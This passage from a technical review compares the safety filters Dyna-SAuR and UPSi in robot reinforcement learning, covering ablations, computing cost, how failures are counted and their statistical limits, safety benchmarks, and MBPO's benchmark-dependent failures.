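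The increase in Walker's failures without the penalty is surprising, because a stricter filter should be safer. One possible reason is that a very strict half-space contains only actions near one corner of the action range, where every motor works at full force. Such a filter would push the robot towards the commands it has practised least.

On the cart-pole, Eisele and colleagues also changed the filter's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98, which halves the effective horizon of 100 steps, and to 0.995, which doubles it. Neither change significantly affected returns or failures.

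None of these experiments removed the penalty for leaving the certain set, which is central to the method, so it is unknown how many real failures the uncertainty estimate prevents in Dyna-SAuR. A comparison with a filter trained in the same model but penalised only for predicted failures would show this. UNISafe's test with the stack of blocks included such a comparison, and the uncertainty penalty reduced failures.

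### Computing time

Dyna-SAuR needs about as much computation as its competitors. The table gives the hours per training run:

| Algorithm | Cart-pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | 8 | 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 26 |
| DH-RL | 7 | 10 |
| Infoprop-Dyna | 14 | 17 |

On Walker, Dyna-SAuR spends most of its time training filters. Three filters at 7 hours each would already take 21 of the 24 hours. Eisele and colleagues suggest reusing the policies from earlier rounds instead of training from scratch, but they have not tested this.

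The final Dyna-SAuR experiments, including the three ablations, took 1,280 GPU hours. Development and runs of the competing methods brought the total to 9,791 GPU hours.

### UPSi on three tasks

Frauenknecht and colleagues took three environments from the XMPSC study and ran each algorithm with eight seeds:

- **Pendulum.** It has to swing up from hanging to upright without entering a 22.5° wedge around the horizontal on one side, so it has to swing up on the other side.
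- **Cart-pole.** The cart has to move from the centre of the track to 1.0, with the track ending at 2.4 and the pole limited to a tilt of 24°. This leaves twice as much room for stopping as Dyna-SAuR's version.
- **Drone.** It has to climb from 0.5 m to 1 m while its roll and pitch stay within 10°. It has 12 state variables and four actions.

UPSi's returns were similar to those of XMPSC and of MBPO and SAC, which ran without a filter. It broke the constraints less often than XMPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that XMPSC does worse on these two because it does nothing to prevent model exploitation, which gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

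The table shows how the two filters worked. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest value across the seeds.

| Task | Filter | Steps without a valid plan | Actions changed | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Pendulum | XMPSC | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 |
| Cart-pole | UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 |
| Cart-pole | XMPSC | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.1 |
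| Drone | UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 |
| Drone | XMPSC | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37 |

The share of changed actions comes from evaluation episodes, and the other figures come from training. On the pendulum, UPSi failed to find a plan in only 11 of 25,600 training steps.

UPSi found valid plans more often than XMPSC, even though it has to satisfy an additional constraint, certainty. One reason may be that it fits a single tube into the constraints instead of one per network. Another may be that the tested version of UPSi always accepts small constraint violations at a high penalty, whereas XMPSC does so only after a series of failed searches. Because of this difference, the two rates don't measure exactly the same thing.

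UPSi also intervened more, changing at least 81% of the control policy's actions on the drone. Each correction is as small as possible, so the drone can still broadly follow the policy, and the corrections did not lower its return. But a policy that the filter corrects at almost every step may be unable to fly the drone without it, as happened in the Crazyflie experiments with weak penalties.

UPSi is at present too slow for most real machines. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second has 0.02 seconds for each, but UPSi needs at least 10 seconds per decision on the drone. At 10 seconds each, the 102,400 decisions in one drone training run would take almost 12 days if made one after another. On the pendulum, UPSi makes up to 25 decisions a second. Comparisons of speed with XMPSC mean little because the two programs use different optimisers.

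The XMPSC paper reported that the method's optimiser usually failed in at most 2% of steps. The 7.15% on the cart-pole is much higher, but Frauenknecht and colleagues had moved the goal to encourage more exploration. They also kept the XMPSC settings that had worked best on the original paper's tasks, while they chose UPSi's settings by a grid search on the new tasks. Some of UPSi's advantage may therefore come from better tuning.

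### What happened before the count began

Dyna-SAuR's failure count excludes the initial data, which was collected without any safety constraints. Walker's 4 million initial steps amount to at least 8,000 episodes, since no episode lasts more than 500 steps. If the robot had fallen in one episode out of a hundred, the count would leave out at least 80 falls. A partly trained reinforcement learning agent collected this data, and the count also excludes any failures during that agent's training.

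PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL cannot learn from a fixed dataset, so Eisele and colleagues let each of them train for as many steps as the dataset contains before counting failures and recording returns. The results therefore exclude the start of training, when both methods probably fail most often. On Walker, this uncounted training also gives PPO-Lagrangian 4 million steps on the task itself, while each of Dyna-SAuR's control policies gets 40,000 real steps plus training in the model.

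On the cart-pole, however, the same rule puts DH-RL at a disadvantage. It had 30,000 steps to train its filter, whereas the original DH-RL experiments used about 5 million for a cart-pole. The result shows that DH-RL needs far more data than Dyna-SAuR, but not how often it would fail with a fully trained filter. Walker gives a better comparison because its 4 million steps are close to the number used in the original DH-RL experiments on HalfCheetah. Dyna-SAuR's advantage on Walker was still at least a hundredfold.

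The failures in the final runs also don't include any that could happen during tuning. Dyna-SAuR uses a different penalty on restrictions and a different range of starting states for each of the two machines, and UPSi uses a different noise bound and planning length for each of its three tasks. A bad setting wastes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot, each setting that an engineer tries could cause a crash.

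In both studies, the method's developers also chose the tasks, the limits and the methods used for comparison. This is normal practice, but it makes independent tests valuable. Both groups have published their code. Repeating the 10 Walker runs of Dyna-SAuR would take about 240 hours on one H100 processor, which many laboratories could manage.

Neither study includes a test on hardware. UPSi assumes the agent knows its current state exactly. A real drone estimates its state from sensor readings that are noisy and slightly out of date, so the tube would have to start wider, leaving less room for planning.

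### What a low count can prove

A short series of tests without a failure says little about rare failures. Suppose that each episode fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is then $(1-p)^n$. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only those values of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%, so the largest rate still compatible with the result is

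$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

One round of Dyna-SAuR has 40,000 real steps, or 80 episodes if each runs for the full 500 steps. If none of them fails, $p_{\max}$ is about 3.7%. A filter that lets the machine fail in one episode out of 30 could easily pass such a test, since it would have a 7% chance of completing 80 episodes without a failure. Much lower rates take much longer to establish:

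| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free episodes needed | Time at 20 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 80 | 33 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 21 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 2.4 years |

Combining runs gives a better estimate of the failure rate. Eisele and colleagues examined the models from the first five rounds of one cart-pole run. If all 10 runs lasted at least that long, together they contained at least 4,000 episodes and at most 10 failures. Ten failures in 4,000 episodes are compatible with failure rates of up to about 0.4%. That is impressive for a machine that is still learning, but it would be far too high for a drone above a crowd.

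The calculation assumes independent episodes, but episodes within a round are not independent because they share a filter and the control policy changes gradually from one to the next. If the filter wrongly permits an action the policy has not yet taken, the machine may complete dozens of episodes safely and then fail repeatedly once the policy starts taking that action. For faults of this kind, the number of separate runs matters more than the number of episodes. If none of 10 runs shows such a fault, it could still occur in up to 26% of runs.

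Small failure counts also make the size of Dyna-SAuR's advantage uncertain, although the advantage is too large to be due to chance. For example, if its 10 cart-pole runs had three failures in total, the data would fit an expected total anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8, so the ratio of its competitors' failures to its own would be uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

Eisele and colleagues' error bars are 99% confidence intervals calculated with a normal approximation, which makes them too narrow for 10 runs. The standard correction for small samples would make them about a quarter wider. The approximation is also inaccurate for counts near zero. If three of the 10 runs had one failure each, it would give an interval from −0.1 to 0.7 failures per run. Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the range from the lowest to the highest of their eight seeds, which is easier to interpret. A ninth run would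 have a 22% chance of falling outside that range.

### Shared benchmarks for safety

Each study used its own adapted tasks, and even the two cart-pole tasks have different tracks and goals. Shared benchmarks would make the methods easier to compare.

The most extensive of these comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which extended the older Safety Gym and ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments. The robots include a simple point robot, a car, a racing car and two four-legged machines, and further tasks use a pair of robotic hands. The robots have to reach goals, push boxes, press buttons or run fast. They should also stay out of hazardous areas, keep to a speed limit or avoid touching pillars, fragile vases and objects that move on their own. Some tasks provide only camera images, and others split control of one robot among several agents.

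Ji and colleagues define safety as keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. This definition suits constrained reinforcement learning better than safety filters, because a robot that bumps into a vase only incurs a cost and hasn't failed for good, as a Walker has when it falls. To test Dyna-SAuR or UPSi on this benchmark, researchers would have to count failures during training in addition to the usual score. The benchmark's moving objects would be a useful challenge, because a filter would have to predict their motion as well as the robot's.

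*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a suite intended to bring control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers together. It provides the equations of motion in symbolic form, so controllers that need known dynamics can be compared with methods that learn them. The comparisons cover control performance, data efficiency and safety. On such a suite, UPSi could be compared with a predictive filter that uses the exact equations, and the difference would show how much is lost by having to learn the model.

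Yuan and colleagues also let researchers add repeatable disturbances to the control commands, the measurements and the machine's inertia. A change of inertia would be a particularly hard test for filters that rely on ensemble disagreement. A drone that picks up a load after training behaves differently even in states that were common during training. If the load is not part of the state, the networks' predictions will still agree there, as they did for the hot brakes, so the filter will not become more cautious.

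### When results depend on the benchmark

A method may do well on several tasks because of the benchmark suite they come from. MBPO became known for its results on OpenAI Gym, but later failed on much of the DeepMind Control Suite. Dyna-SAuR's Walker is the Gym version, which has 17 state variables, and UPSi trains its policies with MBPO.

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found the same problem in a second Dyna-style algorithm, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), which trains on a compressed version of the state and builds on a different model-free learner from MBPO's. On the six tasks where they had studied MBPO's failure in detail, ALM also failed to improve on a random policy, but it learned well without its imagined data.

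The accuracy of MBPO's model partly explains these results. On six Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the true values. On the six failing tasks, it stayed above 25%, and on two of those, both with a one-legged hopper, it stayed above 100%. The more imagined data the learner used, the lower its return.

Inaccuracy in the learned model explained only part of MBPO's poor performance. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the model with the simulator, which made every imagined step exact. MBPO could then learn on tasks where it had previously made no progress, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not learn faster than SAC.

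MBPO's intensive training may be another cause. It updates its networks 20 times per real step, compared with once in SAC, and networks that train so much on early data can lose some of their ability to learn from later data. Resetting the policy and the critic every 20,000 steps allowed MBPO to beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin on two tasks with a four-legged robot. But SAC also benefited from the same resets, and with them it did better than MBPO on most tasks. Dyna-SAuR trains new policies in every round, which may protect it from this problem.

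The failures went unnoticed for years, although MBPO had around a thousand citations by late 2024. Only two earlier studies had reported results for it on the DeepMind suite. One obstacle was computing time: a comparison on six tasks would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor with the original program. A faster version by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil took about four days.

Dyna-style learning can still work well despite these results. DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on imagined data, is among the most data-efficient methods on the DeepMind suite. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later fixed most of MBPO's failures without harming its results on Gym.

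Poor reward predictions, one of the faults they repaired, should not affect Dyna-SAuR, because its networks predict only the next state and the program calculates the reward from that state with a known formula. Poor state predictions would be more serious, since both the filter and the control policy train on them. The certain set might not reveal them, because its threshold is relative to the model's own uncertainty.

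The two tasks that the repair did not solve are relevant to walking robots. Both use the hopper, whose state includes a contact sensor reading that jumps when the foot touches the ground. The networks predict a single bell-shaped distribution for each variable, which fits such jumps poorly. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but still not at hopping. Walker's state contains only positions, angles and speeds, so Dyna-SAuR has not yet been tested on this difficulty in its most direct form. A test on the hopper with its sensor would show whether the certain set excludes predictions that the networks cannot get right, or whether all seven networks make the same mistake.
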